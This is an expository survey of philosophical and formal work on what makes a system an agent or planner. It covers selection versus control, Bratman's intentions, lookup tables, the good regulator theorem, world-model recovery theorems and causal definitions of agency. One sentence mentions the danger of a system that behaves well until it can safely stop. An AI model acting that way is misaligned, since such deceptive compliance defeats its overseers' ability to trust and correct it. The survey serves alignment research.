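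Demski compares five systems to ask when a powerful controller becomes an agent. A bottle cap has no meaningful sensors or actuators and does one job very predictably. A thermostat adds feedback, and its dial represents the target explicitly. A plant resembles a very complicated thermostat and is more flexible, but it has so many sensors and responses that no single part stores the target. A guided missile can also use a simple world model to track an aircraft. A chess program adds search. It still has to control the game, since it can't take a move back, but before each move it can try out any number of moves inside the computer.

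Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only systems that search through options and compare them. Demski thinks systems can be agent-like without doing this. A plant, for example, achieves complicated goals in complicated surroundings. A missile may represent its target, model where the target is going and calculate how to hit it, but it would have no goal under Hubinger and colleagues' definition because it uses a formula instead of comparing options. A system could also steer powerfully toward something harmful without any search. Demski grants that search matters for one danger, which is that a system could work out that it should behave well until it can safely stop.

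This is a convincing argument against making search necessary for agency, but it leaves open which criterion should replace it. If feedback were enough, the thermostat would count as an agent, and we would be back to the cyberneticists' criterion. Requiring a world model would exclude the plant, which Demski considers fairly agentic. Demski suggests that someone might invent a measure of "control power" that rates bottle caps very low and systems with elaborate feedback high, but doesn't provide one.

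Selection and control often occur inside each other. The best-known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it, as the chess program does, and the search can only be as good as its model. For example, a navigation system might compare 1,000 routes on its map and pick the fastest, which is about 10 bits of selection. If that route crosses a bridge that closed last week, the car arrives late, so the system has controlled the car badly even though it selected the best route on its map. Searches also produce controllers, as when evolution produces a plant. A clever search needs some control of its own, because each option it evaluates takes time it can't get back.

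The distinction between selection and control is hard to define exactly. Perfect feedback on each option, a criterion Demski considers, is not what defines selection, since many search algorithms work with noisy feedback and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Nor is it enough that earlier choices don't affect later ones. A gambler choosing among slot machines meets this condition, because the machines pay out at the same rates whatever the gambler has played before, but still faces a control problem because every pull costs money. A better proposal is that only the final result of a selection process matters, but this misclassifies natural selection, in which every generation has to live with its results. Demski ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system, both needed for the chess program, but admits to remaining somewhat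 confused.

### Planning with rules of thumb

Ramana Kumar and Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *P₂B* (2021), which is mainly about why planners try to become better at planning, defines planning as using a world model to predict the consequences of different courses of action and then taking actions whose predicted consequences are good. This sounds like Hubinger's internal search applied to actions, except that it includes carrying out the plan. The definition also counts any relevantly similar procedure as planning.

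Realistic planners have to take shortcuts. A chess program may play its first ten moves from a stored list and start searching only when the list runs out. A person thinks about the route to a new office but not about the route to the kitchen. Kumar and Kokotajlo describe such a system as having a bag of heuristics for when to calculate consequences and what to do otherwise, which gives similar results with less computation. Such a system still seems to plan. In a footnote, they extend this account of planning to systems that use only heuristics, provided that they behave as if they were calculating consequences and picking the best action, at least in some relevant class of environments.

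At that point the definition has shifted from what happens inside a system to how it behaves, and it no longer requires a world model. A reader of the essay objected that a table listing the best action for every situation would seek resources and avoid being destroyed, as planners do, but could never improve its planning. Another reader replied that under this definition anything that acts like a planner is one, so the table plans too. Kumar and Kokotajlo say that their eventual definition of an agent will resemble Dennett's intentional stance.

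Which systems count as planners by this criterion depends on the class of environments considered. The sphex wasp behaves like a planner as long as nobody moves her prey. A thermostat does what a planner who wanted 20 degrees would do with a heater and a switch, but a planner would also call someone to repair the heater if it broke. Kumar and Kokotajlo note that replacing calculation with heuristics tends to narrow the range of environments in which a system behaves like a planner, but they decline to say how wide the range must be. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports planning-like behaviour in simulated foragers that had no world model. These foragers would probably count as planners in the environments where they learned to forage, but whether they would elsewhere is less clear.

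This vagueness may not matter for Kumar and Kokotajlo's purposes, because they want to explain why planners are so effective, and a large enough table would be just as effective as the planner it copies. It matters more to someone searching the sealed box, who needs to know whether to look for a planner inside or test the box in many environments.

### Six ways of choosing what to do

Kokotajlo later sorted algorithms into six levels, borrowing an idea from Dennett. Each level costs more to compute than the one below but works in more situations. A forager who comes across a red berry could use any of them:

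1. *Do what worked for your ancestors.* The forager avoids red berries by instinct, because ancestors with that instinct survived.
2. *Do what worked for you.* The forager once ate a red berry and was sick.
3. *Do what worked for others like you.* The forager saw a similar creature eat one and fall ill.
4. *Do what worked in your imagination.* The forager predicts what would follow from eating the berry, waiting or trying the next bush, and chooses the plan with the best predicted result.
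5. *Think in ways that have worked for you.* The forager has learned from experience how many plans to consider, and when it is worth stopping to think at all.
6. *Think in ways that worked for others, or that you predict would work.* The forager copies a botanist's method for identifying plants, or works out in advance that the method would fail for mushrooms.

Planning starts at the fourth level. A system on the first three levels can only repeat something that has already worked for somebody, while one on the fourth can predict the results of an action that nobody has tried and choose it. The difference may be hard to see in practice when there are successful examples to copy, because a skilled imitator then behaves much like a planner. When there are none, the imitator falls behind. Kokotajlo considered making the fourth level the threshold for agency, but came to prefer a definition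 based on how systems accumulate resources.

The two highest levels apply the earlier methods to thinking itself. In Kokotajlo's example, someone brushing their teeth may plan each movement the first few times, then learn a routine and stop paying attention. A system can also learn to decide when to rely on the routine.

A reader placed most people at levels 4 and 5, the game-playing program AlphaZero at level 5, and the language model GPT-3 at level 4 when suitably prompted. Kokotajlo put people at level 6, though most of their thinking happens at lower levels. They disagreed partly because level 6 combines copying other people's ways of thinking, which people do all the time, with working out a better way of thinking just by imagining how it would go, which few can do. Kokotajlo agreed that these should be separate levels.

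A system can also reach a higher level without the lower ones. A simple chess program plans but never learns from its own games or imitates other players. The network with frozen weights is harder to place. Its weights can't change, so in one sense it is at level 1, with training taking the place of its ancestors. But its fixed rule may include steps that amount to planning, as the reader assumed for GPT-3. Its level therefore depends on whether we describe how it acquired the rule or how it applies it.

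### Plans as commitments

After producing a plan through search or imagination, an agent has to keep it until it is time to act. Michael Bratman's theory of intention is about this second stage. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) describes people as "planning creatures" who settle in advance what they will do, sometimes by picking one of several equally attractive options. This makes an intention different from a desire. Someone who knows there isn't time today to both play basketball and finish a paper can reasonably want to do both, but it would be irrational to intend to do both.

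In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives two reasons for deciding in advance. There may be no time to think at the moment of action, and people have to coordinate with others and with their own later activities. In one example, a traveller intends to meet an old friend on Sunday afternoon and fly home to San Francisco that evening. The intention to fly means the traveller must decide how to get to the airport. The intention to meet the friend rules out the afternoon limousine, so the traveller compares only the bus and a cab, weighing cost against speed. Plans are partial, and people fill them in as they go, with each decision narrowing the options for the next.

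For this to work, people can't keep reopening their decisions. In another of Bratman's examples, someone chooses the theatre over a piano concert and arrives to find that the tickets cost more than expected. Reconsidering might favour the concert, but the gain would be too small to justify the time and trouble. So it can be reasonable to carry out an intention even if it would have been reasonable to abandon it after reconsidering. Deliberating carefully each time about whether to reconsider would also take too long, so people rely on habits, which Bratman judges by how well they serve the person's desires over the long run.

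This theory became a design for AI systems in 1988, when Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack proposed an architecture that stores intentions separately from beliefs and desires. Cariani explains in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that a filter discards options that conflict with existing plans, while an override lets some of them through for consideration. The override must take less computation than full deliberation, or the system might as well deliberate about everything. Cariani proposes that a system should reconsider when a conflicting option looks good enough in some respect that the system can check with almost no effort. For example, someone who has booked a trip to New York might reconsider on hearing that a favourite artist is playing nearby, without first comparing the two trips in full.

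The criteria of commitment and search classify some systems differently. A chess program that searches afresh before every move is the clearest example of an optimiser among the nine systems, but it has no commitments, because nothing holds it to the line of play it preferred a move ago. It doesn't need commitments if it can search quickly enough. A firm that adopts a budget in January does have commitments. Its managers reject any project that doesn't fit the budget, without weighing its merits, and they don't reopen the budget every time a price changes.

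Some philosophers doubt that an intention is a state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) discusses the view that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it, however little one has done. On this view, looking for a stored plan would be a mistake. But if someone who intends to walk home by the shortest route takes a wrong turn, it is hard to say what they are on the way to doing without mentioning what they had in mind.

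### The critique from reinforcement learning

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, criticises Bratman from the perspective of reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn from rewards which actions to take. It defines planning as simulating the outcomes of future decisions using a model of the environment. On this definition, planning is a form of deliberation, so an intention can't end deliberation before planning begins. It also argues that people don't choose a goal first and then look for means, because the value of a goal depends on the steps that lead to it. Even deciding to have a drink can include simulating how the arm would reach for the glass.

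The evidence comes from experiments with several stages of choice. Suppose that button A usually leads to room 1 and button B usually leads to room 2. Someone presses A, lands in room 2 instead and wins a prize there. A person who just repeats what worked would press A again, but a person who simulates the outcomes would press B, because B is more likely to lead to room 2. In tasks like these, people's first choices reflect both the later rewards and the chances of reaching them. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) report in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* that cognitive scientists now mainly model human planning as a search through a tree of decisions.

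The critique seems right about how people decide in the first place. Someone who knows that every route to the airport is terrible may well decide not to fly. But it partly misses Bratman's point that intending to fly settles only whether to fly, and then raises the question of how to get to the airport. Bratman's case also rests on the time and effort that thinking takes. If a trip has five stages with ten options each, there are 100,000 complete trips to simulate. According to the abstract, simulations can group small actions into larger units, which helps, but so would settling some stages early.

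Another abstract from the same conference, *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2026), defends a view closer to Bratman's. Suppose someone has to do an unpleasant task before Friday and could postpone it every day from Monday to Thursday, at a growing risk that something will get in the way. People often manage to do such tasks early in the week, and the abstract argues that this is hard to explain if every decision is only about the next step. It rejects three replies. The first is that doing the task early proves it wasn't unpleasant compared with the alternatives, but this explains the temptation away. The second is that people group the steps together by simulating them, and the third is that they see the risk growing and adopt a general policy of not delaying. The abstract concludes that memory must store the commitment itself, as well as facts and past experiences.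 The third reply seems the hardest to dismiss, but a policy that someone adopts on Sunday and follows on Monday without recalculating is very close to what Bratman means by an intention.

### Goals without scores

Hubinger and colleagues assume that a planner's goal is a function that scores its options. In *On Goal-Models* (February 2026), Richard Ngo suggests that the goals of intelligent agents are more like world models, except that they represent how the agent wants the world to be. A utility function scores every possible world, usually based on a few simple features, so it is global but shallow, while a goal-model is local but deep. For example, an architect with a great cathedral in mind knows how its parts should fit together and which changes would bring the building closer to the ideal, but may be unable to score a random cathedral or say whether a 40% chance of one is better than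 a 60% chance of another.

Ngo connects this to Demski's distinction between selection and control. A missile fixed on its target doesn't calculate how bad it would be to miss in each direction, and a chief executive keeping a company on course may not either. Steering this way works only near the goal. A high school student who wants to run a major company is too far from that goal to steer toward it, and first has to select a plan. Ngo suggests that people select plans that fit their idea of who they are, and that maintaining this self-image is also a form of control. One reader objected that choosing a career is control from the start, because the student gets only one career. A dancer who learns six dances and lets a coach pick the best is closer to selecting.

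If Ngo is right, looking inside a planner for a table or formula of scores could miss its goal. But Ngo calls the idea inchoate and admits not knowing exactly what a world model is, so it isn't yet clear what to look for instead. Another reader compared a goal-model to a program and a utility function to the list of the program's outputs. Different programs can produce the same list, so two agents could rank every outcome identically and still have different goals in Ngo's sense.

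A third reader offered a working example, the *decision transformer*, which is a network that learns to predict what happens in recorded games. To make it play, someone specifies that the player eventually wins and has the network predict the player's next move. It plays reasonably well without a utility function or any comparison of moves, but it doesn't reliably choose the move most likely to win. Suppose 90% of recorded players make a safe move that wins half the time, and 10% make a bold move that wins nine times out of ten. In 100 games, the safe move leads to 45 wins and the bold move to 9, so the network predicts the safe move five times out of six. Hubinger's definition excludes this system because it doesn't search, and Kumar and Kokotajlo's includes it only in games where winners' most common move is also the best one.

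## Whether behaviour can show that a system plans

Finding a search process inside a system requires access to its workings, which may be hard to get for a firm or a bacterium. It would be easier to infer the search from the system's behaviour. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), John Wentworth asks when this is possible. He considers a system that reliably steers distant parts of the world into a small share of their possible states, in many different circumstances, and asks whether it is very likely to contain a world model and a search process.

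Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) looks for three parts: a world model that updates with observations, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values for selecting the preferred result. Dovetail's page *Agent structure problem* calls the claim that agent-like behaviour probably implies agent-like structure a "pre-formal conjecture". Altair thinks even "conjecture" is too strong, because nobody has defined the terms exactly enough to prove or disprove anything. He adds that a disproof would be as exciting as a proof.

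### A table that copies a planner

A *lookup table* can copy a planner's behaviour without planning, so the simplest version of the claim, that anything that behaves like a planner must plan, is false. A table of moves could replace the chess program, for example. For the robot vacuum with two squares, the table would list what a planner does after every possible sequence of observations.

The robot makes one of four observations at each step, so the table needs 4 rows for the first step, 16 more for the second and 64 more for the third. For $T$ steps, the total is

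$$4 + 4^2 + \dots + 4^T = \frac{4^{T+1} - 4}{3}$$

| Steps | Rows in the table |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 84 |
| 5 | 1,364 |
| 10 | 1,398,100 |
| 20 | about 1.5 trillion |
| 133 | more than the atoms in the observable universe |

Each row takes two bits, enough to record one of four actions. The table for nine steps takes about 700,000 bits, and the one for ten steps takes about 2.8 million. A planning program of a million bits would be longer than the nine-step table but shorter than the ten-step one, and it would stay the same length however long the robot ran. So if a small system keeps doing well for a long time in varied circumstances, it probably isn't using a table.

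Alfred Harwood makes this argument precise in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*. Suppose someone tests a program on $K$ inputs, and all the inputs and outputs are different. A lookup table that produced these answers would have $2K$ entries. Even with the best possible compression, distinguishing the entries takes at least $\log_2(2K)$ bits each on average, so the table takes up at least $2K \log_2(2K)$ bits. For 512 inputs, this is 1,024 × 10 = 10,240 bits. If a 10,000-bit program gets all 512 answers right, it isn't a lookup table. Reaching this conclusion requires knowing the program's length, because some lookup table can match any finite set of answers.

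Many programs that aren't lookup tables still don't plan, and some contain a table as one part. For example, a program that squares the last digit of a number could calculate the digit and then look up its square in a table with ten rows. A reader of Harwood's essay objected that almost all real programs mix calculation and lookup, so which algorithm a program uses matters more than whether it is a lookup table. Harwood replied that the distinction still helps predict what a program will do with untested inputs.

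It is hard to tell from the outside which algorithm a program uses, even for an observer who sees more than its answers. *When does external behaviour imply internal structure* gives the example of quicksort, which sorts a list by choosing one item as a pivot and separating the items that belong before it from those that belong after it. Another program might sort the same lists just as fast, and compare the same items in the same order, without having anything that corresponds to a pivot.

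### Small and robust systems

Altair plans to take a large class of policies, run each of them in many environments, discard those that do badly or have long descriptions, and see whether the rest have agent structure. The environments have to be varied. If they are all mazes without loops, a robot can always get out by following the left-hand wall, without a world model. The limit on length can't be too strict either, since a ten-line program has limited capabilities. Ideally, a theorem would give the minimum amount of agent structure a system must have, based on its size, running time and performance.

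In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, Alex Flint suggested several systems that affect distant parts of the world without planning, including a virus that can make people all over the world cough and a script that can take over other computers through a flaw in their operating system. Other readers replied that these systems aren't robust. People become immune to the virus, and the script stops working when someone fixes the flaw. A planner would look for another flaw. An ordinary thermostat isn't robust in this sense either. One reader suggested that a robust one would keep a room warm even if a hostile civilisation were trying to cool it.

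Flint also argued that a system can plan without a separate world model. Flint's example is a program that improves its plan in small steps. At each step it generates several models of the world, checks how well each fits its observations, and adjusts the plan to do better in all of them, giving more weight to the models that fit best. Then it discards the models and generates new ones. Flint argues that this program eventually reaches the same plan as one that works out what the world is like before it plans, though it generally needs more computation. Someone searching its memory would never find a model that represents its overall beliefs.

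A need for efficiency may produce agent structure even where good performance alone doesn't. In another of Flint's examples, a computer sends out simple robots every day and makes more of the ones that collect the most resources. This process improves slowly, and it is hard to say where it has a world model. Engineers could speed it up by training a network to predict how well a robot design will do, then searching for designs with good predictions. The faster version clearly has a model and a search. Efficiency may not require this structure, though, because Flint suspects that engineers have simply settled on one design among many.

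### Orders of information processing

Another response is to stop relying on outward behaviour. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, argue that behaviour can be misleading because the best poker player may lose with bad cards, and because very different mechanisms can produce the same actions. They propose looking at how a system transforms information, and they distinguish three classes:

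- *Class I* systems react to their current input and have no memory.
- *Class II* systems have a memory, so their response also depends on past inputs, but the rule for combining past and present inputs never changes.
- *Class III* systems change their own rule as a result of what they do.

In the simplest Class III system, a rule $T_t$ turns the input $I_t$ into the output $R_t$, with some random error $\varepsilon_t$, and the output then helps determine the next rule:

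$$R_t = T_t[I_t] + \varepsilon_t, \qquad T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)$$

Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. They simulated one device of each class and plotted its output against a regularly repeating input. A simple thermostat switch produced two straight lines. A memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it, traced the same loop repeatedly because its response depended on earlier inputs. When they added a mechanism that adjusted the memristor's sensitivity, the loop gradually drifted.

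The boundaries between the classes are unclear. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats under Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats under Class II, but the two names mean the same thing. The boundary between Class II and Class III is also uncertain, because $G$, the formula that changes the rule, is itself fixed. If we count $T_t$ as part of the system's memory, the whole system follows a fixed rule and belongs in Class II. A recurrent neural network with frozen weights raises the same problem. Its response to a given input still changes, because it carries information from one step to the next, and Kagan and colleagues put such networks in Class III. A chess program that searches well but never learns from its games seems to fail their condition, although it clearly plans.

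The lookup table problem also applies to their measurements. The loops are plots of inputs and outputs, so a large enough table of past inputs could reproduce them, including the drift.

### The good regulator theorem

Theorems about agent structure have made more progress on world models than on goals or search. The best known is from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), whose abstract claims that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* warns that the original paper makes misleading claims and doesn't clearly state what it proves.

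In the theorem, a regulator observes a disturbance and responds, and the disturbance and response together determine an outcome. The regulator is successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible (technically, if it minimises the outcome's entropy). Suppose the temperature outside is 0, 10 or 20 degrees, and a heater can add 20, 10 or 0 degrees. A regulator that adds 20 degrees on cold days, 10 on mild days and none on warm days always keeps the room at 20 degrees, so it is perfectly successful. By this measure, keeping the room at exactly 40 degrees would be just as good.

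Conant and Ashby proved that a regulator of this kind always responds to the same disturbance in the same way, provided it is not needlessly complicated. The condition is needed because a regulator with two identical heaters could toss a coin each day to choose between them, and the room's temperature would be just as predictable. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) therefore note in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem doesn't cover every good regulator.

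Calling the regulator a model makes some sense in the heater example, since you can work out the outside temperature from what the heater does. But if the room is a deep cellar where the weather makes no difference, the simplest good regulator does the same thing every day, and under the theorem this constant response still counts as a model of the weather. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, concludes that such a permissive definition of a model provides no evidence that agents need one.

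Several people have tried to repair the theorem. Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) covers partly random outcomes and regulators that have imperfect knowledge of the disturbance. It builds on work by Wentworth, whose "Gooder Regulator" theorem adds a more demanding task, in which the regulator must store its observations before it learns which of many games it will play. If the games are varied enough, the smallest memory that allows perfect play in all of them must preserve the probability of each possible state of the world. Such a memory is much closer to what people usually mean by a world model.

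Virgo and colleagues instead redefine what it means to have a model. Under their definition, an observer can interpret a system as having a model if the observer can assign a belief to each of the system's internal states, and these beliefs change sensibly as the system acts and receives information. A belief here is a set of states the environment could be in.

Suppose, for example, that a thermostat checks the temperature once a minute, and the room warms by one degree a minute with the heater on and cools by one degree a minute with it off. If the room starts at 19 degrees with the heater on, it reaches 20, the heater switches off, the room falls back to 19 and the cycle repeats. An observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 degrees and "off" as the belief that it is at 20. The beliefs update correctly, because someone who believes the room is at 19 degrees and runs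 the heater for a minute should then believe it is at 20.

Virgo and colleagues proved that a deterministic system that acts in discrete steps can keep things within acceptable limits indefinitely, from some starting point, if and only if an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that update consistently and according to which its goal is always satisfied. The observer decides what the system's goal is and has some choice about which beliefs to attribute to it. If the room might start anywhere between 17 and 22 degrees, for instance, the observer could interpret "on" as the belief that it is between 17 and 19 and "off" as the belief that it is between 20 and 22.

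The theorem also applies to a doorstop, whose model is trivial because its only belief, that the door is where it should be, never changes. A detective who rules out one suspect after another has a model that is far from trivial. Virgo and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in how closely the detective's internal state and the environment affect each other, but they don't yet have a measure of this, so the theorem can't distinguish agents from doorstops. They also don't share Conant and Ashby's view that designing a good regulator has to begin with building a model.

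### Recovering a world model from choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger result in *General agents contain world models*. If an agent is competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy contains an accurate model of its environment, and someone who can only give it goals and watch what it does can recover this model.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent can see which state it is in and has at least two actions, and the probabilities of what each action leads to never change. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. A subgoal might be to reach a certain state eventually or in the next step. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's *depth*. The theorem also assumes that the agent doesn't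 randomise and that, for every goal up to depth $d$, its probability of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible. If $\delta$ is 0.2, for example, the agent succeeds at least 80% as often as a perfect agent would. Unlike the theorems about expected utility, this theorem doesn't require the agent to have consistent preferences.

Suppose the floor is slippery, and when the robot vacuum tries to move from A to B it succeeds 35% of the time. We want to find this number, which we'll call $p$, without looking inside the robot or watching it slip. We ask the robot to try the move 20 times, returning to A whenever necessary, and to achieve one of two results: at most $k$ successes, or more than $k$. It has to commit itself with its first action, for example by sucking for "at most $k$" and doing nothing for "more than $k$". After that, it can't improve its chances, because the floor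 determines how many moves succeed. The probability of at most $k$ successes in $n$ tries is

$$P(X \le k) = \sum_{r=0}^{k} \binom{n}{r} p^r (1-p)^{n-r}$$

| $k$ | At most $k$ | More than $k$ | A perfect agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.5% | 75.5% | more than 5 |
| 6 | 41.7% | 58.3% | more than 6 |
| 7 | 60.1% | 39.9% | at most 7 |
| 8 | 76.2% | 23.8% | at most 8 |

The choice switches at $k = 7$, so we estimate $p$ as 7/20, or 0.35. The estimate is exact only because 35% of 20 is a whole number. We can recover all the probabilities that govern the environment by repeating the procedure for every state, action and result.

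The method also works on agents that make mistakes. If $\delta$ is 0.5, the robot may choose the less likely result as long as that result is at least half as likely as the other. It could therefore make either choice at $k = 6$ or $k = 7$, but still has to choose "more than 5" and "at most 8". The first switch comes at 6, 7 or 8, so our estimate is between 0.30 and 0.40. In general, the error is at most

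$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(d-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the estimate. A goal with $n$ tries has depth $2n + 1$, because each try has two subgoals (making the move from A, then getting a particular result) and the opening action is one more. With 20 tries, the bound is about 0.11 for a perfect agent and 0.15 for one with $\delta = 0.5$. With 2,000 tries, it falls to 0.011 and 0.015. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one must have very accurate information about its environment if it can do this for long enough goals.

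A robot may still have little information about rare events. If a move succeeds once in a thousand tries, a robot that tries it 20 times has a 98% chance of seeing no successes. In that case it will choose "at most 0" immediately, and our estimate of $p$ will be zero.

### Why one-step goals are different

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goals all concern the very next step doesn't need such a model. Suppose the robot can move to B by rolling or jumping, and its only goal is to be on B after one step. If rolling works 90% of the time and jumping 80%, it should roll. It should also roll if the figures are 20% and 10%. The robot only needs to know which action is better, so its choice doesn't reveal how well either one works.

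If all actions have the same chance of leading to each result, every choice is optimal, whatever that chance is. The same policy is therefore compatible with any value of $p$ from 0 to 1, so no method could recover the probabilities from the policy. The choice between "at most $k$" and "more than $k$" is more informative because it compares one action's successes with a fixed number rather than with another action's successes.

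### Tests and extensions

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, then recovered a model of the environment from each agent's choices. With the longest goals, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.155 for the agents with the least experience and 0.031 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still worked well on average. The agents planned with explicit world models they had learned, so the experiment shows that the method can recover an existing model, but doesn't test whether agents trained without one still acquire one.

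The theorem originally applied only to agents that see everything and never randomise. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both restrictions for $\delta$ below 0.5. At 0.5, a robot could toss a coin every time it had to choose between "at most $k$" and "more than $k$". It would succeed half the time, which is at least half as often as a perfect agent, so it would meet the standard even though we could learn nothing from its choices.

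Cifuentes also showed that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. On the slippery floor, a perfect agent would choose to aim for two failures in a row (42% likely) over one success (35%), but one success over three failures in a row (27%). These two choices show that the chance of success, $p$, is between 0.318 and 0.382.

### What a recovered model leaves open

Richens and colleagues' theorem is much stronger than the good regulator theorem because the recovered model predicts what the environment will do. A thermostat can satisfy Virgo and colleagues' definition by switching between two states, but an agent needs detailed information about its environment to satisfy the assumptions of Richens and colleagues' theorem. This is a good reason to expect very general agents to have world models, however their designers built them.

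The theorem doesn't help much in finding out what an agent wants, because the experimenter supplies the goals. Planning uses a model and a goal to produce a policy, and methods for inferring goals from behaviour usually start with a policy and a model. The theorem's method instead uses a policy and a goal to infer the model, so it can't be used on a system that doesn't accept instructions. It also doesn't apply to a guided missile, which pursues one kind of target and can't take on a wide range of new goals.

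Richens and colleagues also acknowledge they haven't shown that an agent uses its model to plan. In Cifuentes's proof for agents that can't see their whole environment, an agent following the best policy uses its information about the environment only for its first choice, then moves at random until it happens to achieve the goal. This is optimal because the goals have no deadline. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if speed mattered.

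Even a lookup table, which never searches, could satisfy the theorem. If it listed a planner's action for every combination of goal and history, it would give the same answers as the planner to every question about $k$, so we could recover the same world model from it. Such a table would be far too large to build, but ruling it out for that reason requires a limit on size, as in Harwood's argument. No theorem yet shows that systems within such a limit must search.

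## Agents as systems whose policy depends on its effects

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Suppose a firm has no costs and would sell 100 units at a price of zero, but loses one sale for every dollar it adds to the price. It earns the most by charging $50. If each extra dollar starts to lose it two sales instead, it sells nothing at $50 and earns the most at $25. A firm that learns of this change will lower its price, so it counts as an agent. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it can't adapt.

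An observer can use this definition without knowing in advance a system's goals or which of its outputs are decisions. The system doesn't have to contain a search procedure or a world model. But the observer needs to run experiments on the system or have a good enough model of it, because a recording of it is not enough.

### Lasting changes and one-off changes

The formal version uses a *structural causal model*, in which an equation determines each variable from other variables and random noise. The model's *causal graph* has an arrow from one variable to another if the second variable's equation depends on the first. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation, for example with a fixed value, and leaving the other equations unchanged.

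In the main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right ($D$). The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and slips to the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$, and the mouse can't see it before choosing. The mouse's position ($X$) and the cheese's location determine whether the mouse gets the cheese ($U = 1$ if it does, $0$ if not). The graph is $D \to X \to U$.

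Kenton and colleagues then add a *mechanism variable* for each of these three variables, which determines how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of $X$, written $\tilde X$, is how slippery the ice is, $\tilde U$ is how often the cheese is on the right, and $\tilde D$ is the mouse's policy. This gives a *mechanised causal graph*, in which mechanisms can also affect each other.

An agent's policy responds to the other mechanisms in its system, whereas researchers who study causality commonly assume that all mechanisms are independent of one another. That assumption holds in most physical systems. For example, the law that relates air temperature to altitude is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one.

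The mouse can respond to a change only if it has a chance to learn about it. Suppose someone puts the mouse on the same three squares every day. If the cheese is mostly on the left from now on, the mouse can find this out and choose differently. Changing where the cheese usually is counts as an intervention on a mechanism. Pushing the mouse onto the left square on a single day is an intervention on an ordinary variable. It changes the mouse's position but not its policy, because the mouse had already settled on a policy and had no warning of the push. An experimenter also needs many days to measure a mechanism, since they can learn little from a single choice about a policy that may be partly random.

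### Moving the cheese

If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese either by arriving on the right when the cheese is there or by slipping to the left when the cheese is on the left:

$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

Going left succeeds the other 30% of the time, so a mouse that wants cheese should go right. The experimenter can change the ice and the cheese and let the mouse learn about each change.

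| $p$ | $q$ | Right finds cheese | Left finds cheese | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 55% | 45% | right |

Reversing the cheese makes the mouse switch sides, so the graph gets an arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$. The mouse also switches when the ice is reversed so that it usually ends up opposite to where it meant to go, which adds an arrow from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$. If the experimenter reverses both, the mouse goes right again. The last row shows that a small change may not affect the policy even though the mouse is paying attention to it, so the experimenter has to try large changes before concluding that a system doesn't adapt.

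The general procedure is to hold all but two variables fixed, vary one of those two, and see whether the other responds. The mouse's graph has six variables including the mechanisms, so there are 30 ordered pairs to test.

### Cutting the links

The mouse adapts to both the ice and the cheese, but the ice matters to it only as a way of getting cheese. The experimenter can show this by cutting links in the graph. To cut the links into a variable, the experimenter changes its mechanism so that it no longer depends on its causes, and again lets the mouse learn about the change.

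An arrow from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$ is *terminal* if it meets two conditions:

- *It survives cutting the effects of $W$.* $\tilde V$ still responds to $\tilde W$ when nothing downstream depends on $W$ any more. This shows that $W$ matters for its own sake.
- *It disappears on cutting the effects of $V$.* $\tilde V$ stops responding to $\tilde W$ when nothing downstream depends on $V$ any more. This shows that $V$ was responding because of what it could bring about.

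To test the arrow from the ice, the experimenter cuts the effects of the mouse's position, for example by tossing a coin each day to decide whether the mouse gets cheese, regardless of where it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to care whether it slips, so reversing the ice doesn't change its policy, and the arrow is therefore not terminal.

Cutting the effects of $U$ doesn't remove the arrow from the cheese, because $U$ has no effects in this graph. The experimenter then cuts the effects of the mouse's choice, for example by building a machine that carries the mouse to the right on three days out of four, whatever it chose. The mouse now gets the cheese 70% of the time when the cheese is mostly on the right, and 30% of the time when it is mostly on the left. Changing its choice wouldn't help, so its policy stays the same when the cheese is moved, and the arrow is therefore terminal.

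### Reading off the agents

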